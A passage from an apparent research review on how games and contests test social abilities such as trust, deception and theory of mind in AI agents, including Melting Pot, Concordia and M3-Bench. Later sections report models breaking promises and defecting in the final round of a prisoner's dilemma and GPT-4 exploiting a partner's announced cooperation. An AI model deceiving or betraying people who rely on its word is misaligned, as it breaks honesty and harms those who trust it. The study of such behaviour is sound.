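Suppose the worst agent gets −200 points and the best gets 10. An agent with 0 points then has a normalised score of 200/210, or 0.95, although it achieved nothing. Similarly, in a game called Coins, the random agent lost so many points that all the trained agents seemed to do well, but none of them had learned to cooperate.

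In other scenarios, the exploiters did no better than random, which set the top of the scale too low and made ordinary agents look better than they were. The random agent scored highest in some cooking scenarios because it stayed out of the bots' way.

### Hypothetical Minds

None of the algorithms performed well on Running With Scissors, a version of rock, paper, scissors played on a map. Players collect items that represent the three moves, then challenge each other. The more of one item a player carries, the more strongly it commits to that move. Neither player can see what the other is carrying.

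Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a language-model agent for such games, using GPT-4. After each encounter, it goes through these steps:

1. It works out from its own reward what the opponent probably played.
2. It checks which of its hypotheses about the opponent predicted this, and adjusts their values.
3. If no hypothesis is reliable enough yet, it writes a new one, taking the best earlier ones into account.
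4. It predicts the opponent's next move and chooses a counter.

The value *V* of a hypothesis changes according to a simple rule:

new *V* = old *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − old *V*)

Here *r* is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. If a hypothesis starts at 0, four correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Above 0.7, the agent relies on it and stops writing new ones. A single wrong prediction then lowers it from 0.76 to 0.23, so the agent quickly looks for alternatives when an opponent changes its strategy. The method resembles the Bayesian observers described earlier, except that a language model proposes the hypotheses instead of choosing from a fixed list.

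Cross and colleagues tested the agent on 30 Melting Pot scenarios, with five episodes each. It did better than all five rival agents in each of the nine two-player Running With Scissors scenarios. Against an opponent that always played rock, it averaged 50.5 points, compared with 17.9 for the next-best agent and 0.2 for OPRE. But in the prisoner's dilemma, OPRE had the highest score in eight of ten scenarios.

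The comparison with OPRE is uneven because Hypothetical Minds received the rules of the game, a written list of nearby objects and a program that plans routes to them, while OPRE received only images and had to learn the rules. A fairer comparison is with PlanReAct, another language-model agent with the same help. The only difference was that PlanReAct formed no hypotheses about opponents. PlanReAct scored 15.6 against the rock player, far below Hypothetical Minds. But against a harder opponent, which always countered the agent's previous move, PlanReAct scored 21.1 and Hypothetical Minds scored 23.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

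The researchers also tested the agent with parts removed. It did worse when it no longer scored and refined its hypotheses. When they kept the scoring but removed the prompts about the opponent's strategy, it did well against opponents that adapted and poorly against those that always made the same move. Cross and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognizing fixed behaviour, which is hard to accept because an agent can notice that an opponent always plays rock without reasoning about the opponent's mind. Without these prompts, the model also produced long, vague plans, so the prompts may have helped mainly by keeping it focused.

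*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) tested the same design with GPT-4o in ordinary rock, paper, scissors, without a map. Seven programs each followed a pattern in 90% of rounds. The simplest patterns depended only on the previous move, and harder ones also depended on who had won. The 218 human participants won 58% to 67% of rounds against the four simplest programs, but only about 40% against the next two and 34% against the hardest, no better than chance. Hypothetical Minds also did better against the simple programs, winning 74% to 77% of rounds against most of them but having little success against the complex ones. However, it did badly against a program that just copied its previous move, which people found easy to beat.

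When the researchers told the agent its opponent's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs. Its main weakness was therefore coming up with the right hypothesis rather than acting on it. GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness in the hide-and-seek experiment in the previous section.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to predict an unfamiliar opponent within a single game. But the agent's hypotheses are mostly about patterns of moves, such as "the opponent counters my previous move". These are behaviour rules of the kind that Povinelli and Vonk thought could explain the chimpanzees' success, except that the agent forms them during the game.

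Later work has applied the approach to other games. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses Hypothetical Minds for comparison in a coordination game called Burrito-AI, adapting it with a new description of the world and new movement controls. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts how many levels of reasoning it attributes to its partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, with unfamiliar partners that were not language models, its average completion time was 48, compared with 56 for the best fixed-level agent. Times varied widely between games, so the true advantage could be smaller. The agent usually treated these partners as not reasoning about others at all.

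### Do the scenarios need the concepts they are labelled with?

Leibo and colleagues include a table of the concepts involved in each substrate, such as deception for Running With Scissors and trust for the stag hunt. They describe the table as a rough guide and warn against treating it as a serious classification, and Agapiou and colleagues repeat the warning. But Leibo and colleagues write in their conclusion that solving Melting Pot seems to require agents that understand trust, forgiveness and deception. This is a much stronger claim, and some of the scenarios do not support it.

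One Running With Scissors scenario has a "gullible" opponent, which tries to see what the other player is collecting and counter it. The intended solution is to feint, for example by starting to collect rock, waiting for the opponent to switch to paper, and then playing scissors. Cross and colleagues did not design Hypothetical Minds to feint, because it chooses its strategy separately from its movements. It still won, averaging 12.9 points, because the opponent often failed to observe Hypothetical Minds properly and kept playing the same move, which was easy to exploit without deception.

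Commons Harvest: Partnership was meant to test trust. Its apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so it takes two players to defend a room. Each has to rely on the other to guard an entrance and not eat too many apples. Leibo and colleagues knew that it was hard to get existing agents to learn this, so they made trustworthy bots for the scenarios by penalising them during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and ate only the apples on its own side.

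Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that these bots do not really understand trust. But if a bot can be a reliable partner by learning to avoid certain squares, a focal agent might also succeed through a similar habit.

We can check whether a scenario needs a concept by working out how well a player could do without it. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a player that always chooses paper gets a perfect result without inferring anything. If the opponent may be a rock, paper or scissors specialist, the player has to find out which one it is facing. Melting Pot includes a scenario like this, and success in it is better evidence of inference than success in the three scenarios that each use only one kind of specialist. Riemer and colleagues' measure, described in the previous section, is based on the same idea.

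A second check is to change only the social fact that should matter. In the partnership game, designers could use two bots that look the same, one of which has previously left its entrance unguarded. An agent that decides whom to trust should share a room with the reliable bot and avoid the other, or at least watch it more closely. To test for deception, designers could put a wall between the players in Running With Scissors. An agent that feints to mislead its opponent should stop when the opponent cannot see it.

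## What winning a social game shows about an agent's abilities

The remark by Leibo and colleagues that solving Melting Pot seems to require an understanding of trust and deception is the first step of a common argument:

1. An agent can do well in this game only if it has a certain social ability.
2. This agent does well.
3. So it has that ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the first premise covers every possible way of playing, while designers mostly think of how a person would play. The second depends on what the score counts and who the opponents are. Contests test both premises well because many teams look for any way to raise their score, including ways the designers never thought of.

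### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that used four mixed-motive games from the suite. One was Clean Up, in which apples grow only while someone cleans a shared river. In another, Territory: Rooms, players claim walls and can permanently eliminate one another. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then ranked them on 51 held-out scenarios with bots the teams had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in this final evaluation beat the best earlier algorithm.

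The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry, which used separate hand-written rules for each game and no learning. In Territory, the entry's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. A neighbour that does not perform the same sequence must be one of the designers' bots, so the agents attack it when they can reach it. In Clean Up, the agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others pick apples. The cleaners switch to picking apples if they have seen no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the water.

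An agent can score highly in these games without being able to reason about others. The agents appear to recognise their friends, share out the work and notice when others are already doing it, and in a sense they do, but the rules they follow refer only to positions, beams and dirt. The agents did not have to work out what other players were likely to do, because the programmers had done so in advance.

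The prisoner's dilemma game is a partial exception. Many of its public scenarios contained bots that cooperate until someone has defected on them a certain number of times, and then defect for the rest of the game. The overall winner's rules for this game were to collect resources, preferably red ones, and then approach the nearest available player, without tracking how anyone had behaved. Of the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail, the winner had the lowest estimated ability in this game. It came first overall because its scores elsewhere compensated for this weakness, so its rank is not evidence that it can deal with partners who retaliate.

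The organisers wanted to measure how well agents achieve their goals in ways that also benefit others, but, as in the earlier Melting Pot tests, the bots' rewards did not count towards the score. High-scoring teams often left the bots with very little. In one Territory game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the map. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and had not considered hand-written agents. They now think they should have ranked the entries separately in each game and used several measures of all players' welfare.

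### Estimating abilities from many scores

An average over 51 scenarios hides where an agent does well. A measurement layout is a statistical model that uses this information to estimate separate abilities. Researchers first label each task with the demands that it makes. In the basic form of the model, the probability of success depends on the difference between the agent's capability and the task's demand:

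P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(capability − demand))

An agent with a capability of 2 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task with a demand of 1, a 50% chance if the demand is 2, and a 27% chance if it is 3. If a task makes two different demands, and the agent has a 73% chance of meeting one and an 88% chance of meeting the other, the model multiplies them to get a 64% chance of success. Strength in one ability therefore cannot make up for weakness in another. Researchers use Bayes' rule to infer the capabilities from the known demands and scores, much as the Bayesian observers inferred goals from actions.

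Trivedi and colleagues used this form in their own analysis. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest with a simpler version, because their labels recorded only whether a demand was present. They used seven demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. The model calculates an entry's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability for that demand if the scenario makes it, or a "base chance" if it does not. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for reciprocity. Its expected score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.6 × 0.95⁶, or 0.44, in one that demands only reciprocity.

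The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did better where the scenario required none of these social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues think the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial behaviour.

This is plausible, but the labels are a weak basis for it, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 16 initial labels always appeared together. "Teaching" and "sanctioning", for example, applied to exactly the same scenarios, so an estimate of one ability is also an estimate of the other. The researchers dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores. Many of the remaining labels were rare, which makes the estimates uncertain. The model does not account for which of the four games a scenario belongs to, so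 an entry that is bad at one game may appear to lack the abilities that game's scenarios are labelled with.

The base chance is also hard to interpret. Because most demands are absent from most scenarios, the model multiplies by the base chance several times in nearly every prediction. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the expected score in a scenario with no demands from 0.70 to 0.48. Almost any entry with a high overall score will therefore have a high base chance. The winner's hand-written rules are more direct evidence that the games did not require the abilities they were meant to test.

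### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a similar contest for language-model agents, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Its five worlds exist only as text:

- In Haggling, merchants bargain over prices.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may be unexpectedly closed.
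- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wages.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

Agents write what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. All entries used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams couldn't win by using a stronger one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as prompts and memory. The organisers also tried to make the first premise true by design, choosing most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain.

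Smith and colleagues tested agents submitted by 25 teams on 14 hidden scenarios. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The organisers ranked the entries by Elo and by three other methods. The same three agents came top under all four, so their lead does not depend on how Elo combines the results.

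Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each world with the abilities they expected it to require, which is better than choosing labels after seeing the scores. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. The best agents differed most from the rational agent in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

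Five worlds are too few to separate this many abilities. The persuasion label applies to every world except Haggling, so its effect is hard to tell apart from Haggling being easier. Only Reality Show has the label for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination has the one for coordination. Agents may have done badly in these worlds for reasons that have little to do with the labels.

Low scores do not show that language models in general lack these abilities, either. Gemma 2 was a small model, chosen partly for its price, that sometimes produced irrelevant text, and it is far behind current models. Several participants reported that their agents did much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. This suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios, a failure that hidden tests are meant to expose.

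### Winning because others break the rules

In a game between language-model agents, one side can also win because the other makes an illegal move. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, examined how often this happened in a contest with 944 agents from 76 teams. They recorded 29,571 games of four kinds:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.
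- The second game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma for three players, who can talk before each decision.
- In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find the right words on a board.
- In Secret Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who try to vote it out.

The table shows how often at least one player made an error in the contest's final stage, which comprised 4,264 of the games.

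| Game | Games with an error | What follows an error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | One retry, then the player forfeits |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The move becomes "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | One retry, then a forfeit; the program corrects some moves itself |

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is misleading because the program replaces any move it cannot read with "cooperate", so an agent that formats its answer incorrectly looks like a trusting partner.

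In Codenames, the best agent in the division for small models played 69 games. An opponent's illegal clue ended 34 of them, and the agent's own illegal clues ended 4. Only the remaining 31 depended on how well the teams gave and understood clues. Errors were more common in Secret Mafia. The top agent in the same division made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Secret Mafia games that broke off early lasted fewer than 3 turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, so players had little time to work out who was in the Mafia.

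Wang and colleagues suggest that a high rank mainly shows that an agent survived its opponents' mistakes if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the games cut short typically end before half their expected length. They conclude that this was true of Secret Mafia. They regard the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma as easier to interpret, and those for Codenames as reflecting both skill and the ability to avoid errors.

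Most of these errors are weak evidence of poor social ability. An agent that gives a word on the board as its clue has broken a rule, but it may still understand how its teammate thinks. An agent that tries to protect an eliminated player has lost track of who is still playing. A good social reasoner could therefore rank near the bottom.

Removing the errors would make the second premise safer, but not the first. The designers included Colonel Blotto because it requires players to model their opponents. One team entered a neural network with only 6.8 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model has. The network had learned from examples that language models produced, but it made its decisions without one, and it won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games. Some ways of dividing the troops may do well against most opponents, so a player could win often without working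 out what any particular opponent will do.

### Which abilities go with winning

Researchers can measure an ability separately and check whether winners have more of it, instead of assuming that the game requires it. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) did this with eight language models in 928 matches of five games. The games involved sharing a limited resource, agreeing on a schedule, forming coalitions, surviving a shoot-out, and choosing the highest number that nobody else chooses. In each round, the agents talked in pairs, then privately predicted what the others would do, then acted.

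GPT-5 had the highest overall Elo rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 24B the lowest, 1420. That 183-point gap predicts a 74% win rate for GPT-5, and Mistral did do better than GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. The differences between models were much smaller when the games were played without conversation. The games were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that skill in calculation alone did not produce the ranking.

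Shoresh and colleagues then tried to predict which of two agents would do better. They report the results as AUC, the probability that the model gave an agent a better chance in a comparison it won than in one it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions from the overall Elo ratings scored 0.67. Predictions from seven measures of how the agents behaved in the match scored 0.75, or 0.82 when each measure could have a different weight in each game.

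The most important measures were influence (how much an agent's messages affected the others) and transparency (how well the others predicted the agent's actions). Next came adaptability (how well an agent learned from earlier rounds) and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind were the least important. Shoresh and colleagues measured theory of mind as the accuracy of an agent's predictions, so success in these games is poor evidence that an agent is good at predicting others.

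Understanding others may still be useful. Accurate predictions show only literal theory of mind, and the earlier experiments with rock, paper, scissors showed that models may not act on their predictions. An agent may also need to understand its partners to influence them. If so, a statistical model that includes both prediction accuracy and influence may give most of the weight to influence, because influence affects the result more directly.

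A language model, GPT-5 mini, rated influence after reading the conversations together with each player's later reasoning and decisions. If one player talks another into a bad deal, the influence rating therefore rises partly because of the event that decides the match. This means the figure of 0.82 describes how well the measures account for completed matches, and does not show that anyone could have predicted the winner beforehand. A second language model gave the same rating as the first only 54% of the time, though 81% of its ratings were within one point of the first model's on a scale from 0 to 3.

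Training experiments also suggest that winning can be a poor measure of a particular ability. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded agents only for winning hidden-role games, in which a secret minority works against the rest. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 at one point but had fallen back to 0.38 by the end of training, and in Spyfall it hardly changed. When they instead rewarded a model for identifying hidden roles from a record of the game, its accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Some improvement is expected when training rewards exactly what the test measures, but the contrast supports their explanation that a win depends on too many things at once, including what the other players say and how they vote. A loss is therefore weak evidence that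 an agent cannot infer other players' roles or intentions.

### What transfer to new games adds

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with rewards for winning, and also tested their agents on games not used in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three hidden-role games: Werewolves, Undercover and Insider. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then played one seat in each game, with copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates, against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The program played each starting position eight times and compared the results, which reduces the effect of luck and may be one reason this training worked better.

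The held-out games were Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. The table gives the model's win rates against Gemma when it controlled a whole team.

| Stage of training | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates from wins and losses | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Second run, after 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |

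Imitation brought almost no improvement on the held-out games (last column), and in the second run the model improved only on the games it had trained on. Without that column, the results would suggest that the model had become a much better social player in every run. Between 180 and 240 updates in the first run, the model continued to improve on the training games while getting worse on the held-out ones. Its speeches became more formulaic, and it made more moves in the wrong format in the held-out games.

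The 54.4% figure is also the most favourable, because He and colleagues chose when to stop training by looking at the held-out games. Ten further runs with lighter training and a fixed stopping point averaged 45.8%. A gain of about 7 points over the untrained model is therefore more typical than one of 16.

The model's results also depended on who it trained with. When it controlled its whole team during training, it did just as well on the trained games but reached only about 47% on the held-out ones. In self-play, where it controlled both teams, it reached 42.8% before training broke down.

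Transfer between games makes winning stronger evidence of social ability, since a trick that works only in Werewolves cannot raise the win rate in Spyfall. However, all six games have a secret minority, and in most of them the players discuss and vote. A general habit such as voting with one's teammates could therefore carry over without any better understanding of the other players. The trained model did coordinate more in Werewolves, where all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 after imitation alone. They won 36 of those 37 games.

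In the held-out games, the share of the majority's votes that fell on a hidden player rose from 47% after imitation to 64%. Coordination alone cannot explain this rise, because a team that agrees on a random target is no more likely to pick a hidden player. The rise is therefore better evidence than the win rate that the model had learned to recognise hidden players, though it may have done so from something peculiar to Gemma's way of writing.

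He and colleagues checked this with an opponent that had not appeared in training, Qwen3.8-27B. Across all six games, the model's win rate on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2%. That is about the same gain as against Gemma. On the hidden side it stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. The model had therefore learned something about finding hidden players that works against at least one other opponent, while what it had learned about hiding seems to have depended on Gemma's habits. (Win rates also do not reveal how a hidden player deceives, or whether it does so at all, which the section on hidden-role games takes up.)

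On a wider set of 17 competitive games, the trained model's Elo rating rose by 42 points, but the gain came from the hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games, simple payoff-table games and games of social strategy did not change significantly.

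## Trust and betrayal

A test of trust has to establish both that an agent made itself vulnerable to another and that it did so because it expected the other not to exploit that vulnerability.

Several other things look like trust. An agent that correctly expects its opponent to play rock, and plays paper, has made a prediction but put nothing at risk. An agent that learned to hunt stags with the same few partners may keep hunting stags out of habit beside a stranger who only wants hares, which exposes it to risk without any expectation about the stranger. An agent that cooperates with everyone is just as exposed, but its expectations play no part, since it would cooperate even with a partner that had cheated it ten times. Being trusted is also different from trusting, because it depends on what others expect, and even a swindler must be trusted to succeed.

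An agent betrays another when it invites the other's reliance, through a promise or past cooperation, and then exploits that reliance. Defecting against a stranger in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is ordinary defection, because the defector never invited the stranger to rely on it. Defecting against a partner that defected first is retaliation. An agent that breaks its word because it lost count of the rounds lets its partner down without intending to exploit it. A player that the rules secretly appoint as a traitor, as in The Traitors (see the next section), is playing its assigned role.

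Researchers should test for trust by changing what an agent has reason to expect while keeping the payoffs the same. A test for betrayal requires a partner that relies on the agent and a moment when the agent would gain by exploiting that partner.

### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard experiment in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995):

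1. Two strangers receive $10 each.
2. One of them, the trustor, sends any part of this money to the other, the trustee. The experimenters triple it on the way.
3. The trustee returns as much as he or she likes and keeps the rest.

If the trustor sends all $10, the trustee has $40. Returning $15 then leaves the trustor with $15 and the trustee with $25, so both have gained. But a selfish trustee returns nothing, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. The trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled money.

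Of the 32 trustors in the experiment, 30 sent money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so trusting left them slightly worse off.

Economists usually measure trust by the amount sent in the trust game, but some people may send money just because they like to give. The economist James Cox tested this in 2004 with the dictator game, a version in which the trustee cannot return anything. People sent an average of $6.0 in his trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. Only the difference of $2.4, or 40% of the amount sent in the trust game, seems to depend on the hope of getting something back.

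Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, gave both games to language models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game, and the researchers conclude that it anticipates reciprocity as people do. The difference is in the same direction as in people, but it barely reaches statistical significance. It is also only $0.6, or 9% of the amount sent in the trust game, so most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 was plain giving.

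The researchers also asked each model to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding how much money to send, and treated a match between this text and the amount sent as evidence of trust. The models played as 53 invented people. One of GPT-4's characters, who said they strongly believed in human goodness, sent $10, while a cautious analyst sent $5. The explanations fit the amounts, but the character description in the prompt may have produced both.

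Another of their games gives better evidence, because it varies the expectation directly. The trustor can take a safe $10 for each player or rely on the other player. If the other player proves trustworthy, both get $15. If not, the trustor gets $8 and the other player $22. If *p* is the probability that the other player is trustworthy, relying on that player is worth

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

The expected payoff from relying on the other player exceeds $10 once *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. As *p* rose, GPT-4 relied on the other player more often, much as people had in an earlier study, while smaller models such as Vicuna-13b hardly changed their choices. When the chance of success was fixed at 46%, GPT-4 relied on another player 72% of the time but accepted an equivalent gamble only 21% of the time, compared with 54% and 29% for people.

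In these games the prompt stated the probability, so the models never had to work out how far to trust anyone. Their training data also very likely included descriptions of the original experiments.

### Learning whom to trust

Outside such experiments, an agent has to estimate *p*, the probability that its partner will cooperate, from what the partner does. Suppose two players repeatedly play a stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare is always worth 3. Hunting the stag has an expected value of 4*p*, so trusting the partner is the better choice when *p* is above 0.75.

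The agent has just met its partner. It thinks the partner is equally likely to be reliable, which means hunting the stag 90% of the time, or unreliable, which means doing so 30% of the time. The chance that the partner hunts the stag in the first round is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The stag is worth only 2.4 at these odds, so the agent should take the hare. It then sees that the partner went for the stag. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is reliable becomes

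(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

After a second stag it becomes (0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.9. The table continues the story.

| What the partner has done | Probability it is reliable | Probability it hunts the stag next | Value of hunting the stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| One stag | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Two stags | 0.90 | 0.84 | 3.36 |
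| Two stags, then a hare | 0.56 | 0.64 | 2.55 |
| Two stags, a hare, then a stag | 0.79 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

After the partner chooses stag once, the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. After the partner chooses stag a second time, the agent should trust it. If the partner then chooses hare once, the agent no longer has reason to trust it until the partner chooses stag again.

The agent can learn this way only if it sees what its partner does while the agent is hunting hares. If it has to join the stag hunt to find out, it must risk catching nothing for a few rounds, or it will never trust anyone.

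The test proposed earlier for Melting Pot's partnership game would also work here. The agent plays with two partners that look alike but have different histories. If it hunts stags with both, it is acting from habit or cooperating unconditionally.

### GPT-4 and forgiveness

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested how GPT-4 responds to a partner that defects once. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, described only by its payoffs, with the choices labelled F and J. The partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection.

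A player updating its beliefs as in the stag hunt example would have trusted the partner again after three cooperative rounds. This comparison cannot show that GPT-4 is unusually distrustful, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gives a higher payoff in any single round, even against a partner that is certain to cooperate, and GPT-4 knew when the game would end. Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and cooperate from then on. GPT-4 still defected in all ten rounds, using the forecast to take advantage of the partner's cooperation.

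GPT-4 did forgive when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it started cooperating again in the third round. It may have concluded that the defection was an accident and that the other player was worth cooperating with. The remark may also have made the prompt resemble the many texts in which people forgive an honest mistake.

Taking turns also requires some trust, because whoever gives way first relies on the other to give way next time. The researchers tested this with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but have different favourites. The partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it correctly predicted the partner's choices from the fifth round. When prompted to write down a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in the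 sixth round. Llama-2 showed a similar gap between predicting and acting in rock, paper, scissors. In the 2025 version of the study by Akata and colleagues, which adds games against real people, the same prompt led to better scores and more successful coordination.

### Partners that wait for a chance to betray

The stag hunt example has a serious gap because it assumes that an unreliable partner shows its unreliability from the start. If the agent must instead tell a reliable partner from an opportunist, which cooperates just as often until it can gain from betrayal, the earlier rounds don't help. Both partners are equally likely to produce any record of those rounds, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief that its partner is reliable at 0.5, however many it observes.

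A single round in which betrayal would earn more than cooperation can provide strong evidence of whether a partner is reliable. If a reliable partner cooperates 90% of the time in such rounds and an opportunist only 10%, one act of cooperation raises the probability that the partner is reliable from 0.5 to 0.9. A test of trustworthiness must therefore let players gain by betraying a partner. The stag hunt does not, because a player who abandons a partner for a hare gets 3 instead of 4.

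Repetition can hide an opportunist even in the prisoner's dilemma. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, use a ten-round version in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards:

- Cooperating throughout earns 10 × 3 = 30.
- Defecting from the start earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.
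- Cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32.

An opportunist that plans ahead will therefore behave perfectly for nine rounds.

M3-Bench tests 11 language models and 50 people with 24 games. In its loan game, the incentive to default depends on the size of the loan. A lender offers up to 10 units at a chosen rate of interest, and the borrower turns each unit into 1.6. The borrower then either repays with interest or defaults, which costs a fixed penalty of 2. At 20% interest, a borrower of 1 unit owes 1.2, so defaulting costs more than repaying. A borrower of 10 units owes 12 and ends up 10 units better off by defaulting. Repaying small loans is therefore little evidence of trustworthiness, because it is in the borrower's own interest. The game's main measure is the overall default rate over eight loans, so a borrower that repays seven small loans and defaults on one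 large one has a default rate of only 12.5%. Reporting defaults separately for loans where defaulting is profitable would be more informative.

Rules can also remove the incentive to betray a partner. In another of the games, both players pay a deposit of 2, which they lose if they break the agreement. A player who breaks it while the other keeps it would earn 5, but losing the deposit reduces this to 3, the same as each earns by cooperating. A player that cooperates here may be relying more on the deposit than on trust in the partner, so the researchers compare the game with a version that has no deposit.

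### A promise to cooperate to the end

In one M3-Bench game, Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, behaved like the opportunist. It played the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, and the two could exchange messages. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the self-interest in Kimi's written reasons on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi's messages stayed friendly but avoided any clear commitment about the final round.

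This fits the definition of betrayal by past cooperation, although GPT-5.1 also knew which round was the last and could have anticipated the defection. In another example from the same game, an agent promised in the ninth round, "I will keep cooperating to the end," then defected in the tenth. If its partner cooperated because of that message, this is as clear a betrayal as these games allow. If the partner also defected, the agent broke its promise but didn't exploit anyone.

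In both examples, the prompt instructed the models to maximise their own total payoff, reminded them that the game would end after the tenth round, and asked them to explain why their action achieved the goal. Defecting in the last round follows from these instructions, so neither example shows that the models tend to betray without such instructions. A better test would repeat the game without them, or with an instruction to keep promises, and count the remaining last-round defections.

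The scores also understate how serious betrayal is for the partner. The behaviour score for this game averages six measures, including how often the agent cooperates, retaliates and forgives. The measure for late betrayal covers the last two rounds, so a single defection in the tenth round halves that measure and takes about 8 points off a behaviour score out of 100.

Xie, Shi and colleagues suggest comparing what agents do, think and say. They find that people are generally more consistent across the three than the best models, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, four of the 11 models were more consistent than people. The comparison is only a rough guide to honesty, because it measures whether the three scores are similar. A model that reasons well but writes clumsy messages looks inconsistent even if it keeps every promise. The share of commitments that an agent honours,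 which M3-Bench also records, is a more direct measure. For trust, it would be most informative to count only commitments that the agent would have gained by breaking.

### The same game as a story or as payoffs

Akata and colleagues used only payoffs and meaningless letters, so that no story could influence the models. Including a story makes a large difference.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns two-player games into 1,535 stories about risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state faces the same decision. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, described in words. Each of 15 models played both sides, without seeing the other side's choice.

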